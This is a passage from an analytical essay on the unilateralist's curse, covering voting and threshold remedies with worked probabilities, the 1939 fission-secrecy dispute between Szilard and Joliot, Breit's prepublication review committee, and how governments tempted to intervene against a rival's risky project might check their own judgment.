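Actors who can't talk to each other can require a higher estimate of an act's value before going ahead, much as a sensible bidder offers less than an item seems to be worth. If the true value and the errors in the estimates both average zero and have a standard deviation of 1, the published paper gives a best threshold of 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four. Recalculating gives the same figures. With four actors, raising the threshold from 0 to 1 cuts the chance that someone goes ahead with an act worth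 −1 from 50% to 9%, but the group would also miss an act worth +1 about 6% of the time.

The third remedy is to defer to a law, an institution or a vote, even if one still disagrees. With five actors and an act worth −1, a majority would wrongly approve it 3% of the time, compared with 58% if any one of them could act alone. Letting one person chosen arbitrarily decide, such as the tallest, would reduce the risk to 16%.

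Deciding who should vote is harder. A vote limited to countries able to cool the planet would leave out those that chose not to develop the aircraft because they thought cooling was a bad idea. It would also leave out most of the people whose weather would change. Bostrom and colleagues suggest there may be a case for excluding a country that intends to go ahead whatever the result. The remaining countries would still have to decide whether to step in.

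### Would-be rescuers

The curse may not strengthen the case for stepping in, even though more possible launchers make a launch more likely. If ten possible launchers each have a 16% chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one does is 82%, just above the 80% break-even point in the AI example. But a careful actor would have to prevent ten possible projects instead of one. And if those ten had been able to launch for years without doing so, the chance for each was probably lower than 16% to begin with.

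The people who might step in can make the same kind of mistake. Suppose five careful governments are watching a hasty one. The true chance that it will go ahead is 60%, which is below the break-even point of 80%, so all five should hold back. Each government estimates this chance with an error that has a standard deviation of 20 points. It steps in by mistake if it overestimates by more than 20 points, and the probability of this is again 16%. The chance that at least one of the five steps in is 58%, and stepping in would raise the risk of extinction from 40% to 50%.

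Governments can also misjudge how careful they themselves would be. In Tan's model, the country that most overrates its own safety has the strongest motive to go first, even if it is no safer than its rival.

A defender of damage control can object that the unilateralist's curse rests on the assumption that an act has the same value whoever performs it, while their whole case is that a careful launch does less harm than a reckless one. This is a good reason not to treat every early launch as the same mistake. But each actor still has to estimate whether its own intervention would be better than holding back, and the one with the highest estimate will tend to move first.

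When governments differ in how much good they would do by stepping in, the highest estimate may be partly right. If these real differences are as large as the errors in the governments' estimates, on average half of the most confident government's apparent advantage is real. Its confidence is therefore some evidence in its favour, but it should discount that confidence heavily. The calculation also assumes that governments are as likely to underrate themselves as to overrate themselves, when overrating is more likely.

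### The secret that one laboratory could break

In early 1939, physicists knew that a neutron could split a uranium atom. If each split released more than one new neutron, a chain reaction might be possible, and perhaps a bomb. The correspondence of Joliot and Szilard shows how Leo Szilard, then in New York, tried to keep the results from Germany. On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a group in Paris, that American physicists were discussing whether to stop publishing on the subject, and promised to cable if they agreed on anything.

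The historian Spencer Weart describes what happened next in *Scientists with a secret*. Enrico Fermi, who was doing similar experiments at Columbia University, had answered Szilard's first suggestion of secrecy with "Nuts!" Two days after Szilard's letter, Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own work and didn't mention secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, and in March the Paris group published its finding that splitting uranium does release neutrons.

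The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. Fermi disliked secrecy but agreed to follow the majority, and the group asked their journal to delay their papers. On 31 March, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would submit papers as usual, to prove who was first, but the journals would wait to print them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists supported the plan, and an American group in Washington promised to cooperate. Niels Bohr went along with it, though he doubted it would work.

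Joliot's group replied that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because the American press had already reported the Washington group's work. Szilard explained that this work concerned a different, harmless effect, but Joliot answered that he would publish. On 22 April his group reported that each split released between three and four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). The result convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments.

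The Paris group acted partly out of self-interest. It wanted credit for the discovery, which would also help it raise money for nuclear power. It also misjudged what others would do. Weart says the French thought scientists everywhere were working on the problem, when only the Columbia group was doing a similar experiment. They also couldn't believe that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. Weart thinks they might have taken the pact more seriously if Fermi or Bohr had written to them.

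In a letter of 19 April, Joliot told Szilard that he accepted an agreement in principle, but that it would work only if it covered every laboratory able to do the research. He was right that such agreements are fragile. If ten laboratories are each 90% likely to keep a secret, the chance that all ten keep it is only 35%.

We can't be sure that publishing did more harm than good. It encouraged German research, which never came close to a bomb, but it also encouraged British research. Joseph Rotblat kept quiet about the possibility of a chain reaction until the war began, then confided in colleagues. Bostrom and his co-authors say that he "unilaterally triggered" the British bomb project by doing so. That seems to exaggerate his role, because by Weart's account the physicist George Thomson had already decided to warn the British government after reading the French paper that spring.

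The Americans did better in 1940. Fermi's group found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor, and colleagues at Columbia persuaded him to keep the result secret. German scientists wrongly concluded from their own experiments that carbon would not work, and relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of. But in June, two physicists at Berkeley published an important step towards making plutonium because they hadn't seen its connection with bombs.

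By then Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, was setting up a committee to review papers on uranium before publication. It let harmless papers through and held back the rest. Breit expected to publish those later with their original dates, so that authors would not lose credit. Journal editors agreed, and within weeks the committee had complete control over what American physicists published on the subject. The fall of France had made it much easier to persuade people. But the committee also gave physicists someone to consult, so they no longer had to judge alone whether a result was dangerous.

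### Objections to the curse

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but thinks society already manages the problem in many fields. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later tests are designed to catch dangerous drugs. Investors back business ideas that most people think will fail, and society benefits from the few that succeed. Armstrong also doubts that a city would start cooling the planet against the world's wishes, because countries have learned to negotiate about such matters.

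He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, where there may be no later test to catch a mistake. He puts future AI in all three groups. Solar geoengineering seems to belong there too, because international rules on it are weak, so his response offers little reassurance to someone thinking of stepping in.

The history of lone dissenters is a more awkward problem. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the world might not be better off if everyone had followed their principle in the past. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most others with access presumably disagreed with doing so. In an earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) admitted that the principle might have required Galileo to obey the Church, and called this "embarrassing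 for our argumentation". They suggest that people may remember dissenters' successes better than their failures, and that the curse may have helped by offsetting too much deference to authority.

*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, argues that this pressure to conform is still strong, and that people should give specific reasons against an act instead of appealing to a general rule. It cites people who did good by acting alone, including Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who made doctors wash their hands. Both cases are good arguments against a general rule of obedience. But Tubman opposed people who profited from slavery, so she wasn't disagreeing with others who shared her aims, and hospitals could easily have stopped the hand-washing if it had done no good. The essay also cites Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in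 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be false and did not report it as an attack, but his case supports restraint. The essay concedes that weapons technology calls for particular caution.

Another objection, a mathematical one, is that fully rational actors wouldn't fall for the curse in its simple form. My decision to act makes a difference only if nobody else acts. If the others act whenever the evidence looks good to them, their inaction means it looked bad to all of them, so I should probably hold back too. In 1998, the game theorists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer analysed similar reasoning among jurors.

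But if everyone reasons this way and always holds back, their inaction no longer reveals what they think, and I have a reason to trust my own evidence again. The way out is to act on good evidence only some of the time. The 2013 version of the paper illustrates this with actors who each see a green or a red light that is right 75% of the time. If good and harmful acts are equally likely and equally important, the results are:

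| Rule | Harmful act happens (5 actors) | Harmful act happens (15 actors) | Good act doesn't happen (5 actors) | Good act doesn't happen (15 actors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always act on a green light | 76% | 99% | 0.1% | almost never |
| Act on a green light with the best probability | 43% | 43% | 14% | 18% |
| Hold a majority vote | 10% | 2% | 10% | 2% |

Rational actors therefore avoid the worst of the curse, because adding more of them no longer makes a harmful act almost certain. They still do much worse than a group that votes. The best probability is 43% with five actors and 15% with fifteen, so each actor also needs to know how many others could act. Bostrom and colleagues discuss this kind of careful reasoning but doubt that real people can do it.

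### What a would-be rescuer should do

A government that thinks it must step in should first consult people who disagree, especially other governments that could step in but haven't. They may know something it doesn't about the rival or the risks of stepping in. In the example with five careful governments, averaging their estimates would cut the chance of a mistaken intervention from 58% to about 1%. If half the variation in their errors came from a shared source, such as the same faulty intelligence report, the chance would fall only to about 10%. The government should therefore look for people who use different evidence, and ask for their estimates before telling them its own.

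Consulting takes time and may alert the rival. Bostrom and colleagues advise people who still disagree after talking to "comply in action, defy in thought". A commenter on the online essay suggests "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." Under both slogans, people still form their own opinions, which is useful because a group gains little from extra members who simply copy each other.

The government should also write down beforehand what would change its mind. It could record how likely it thinks a launch is, what evidence would bring that estimate below the break-even point, and when it will review the estimate. For example, it might agree to stand down if inspectors found no special aircraft by a certain date. Groves had no such rule for the German bomb. A written rule can't stop a government from changing the terms later, but it makes the change easier for others to see.

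Finally, it should accept a check from someone who gains nothing if it goes ahead. Critch would rather have governments than AI companies stop dangerous projects, which is a step in this direction, but a government can also be the most alarmed of several, as Israel was in 2007. A panel from several countries would be better. It should decide by majority, because if every member had a veto, the most cautious one would always decide. The panel also needs to exist before the emergency, since a government that believes it has a week to act is unlikely to wait while one is set up. Breit's committee began work about eighteen months before the United States entered the war.
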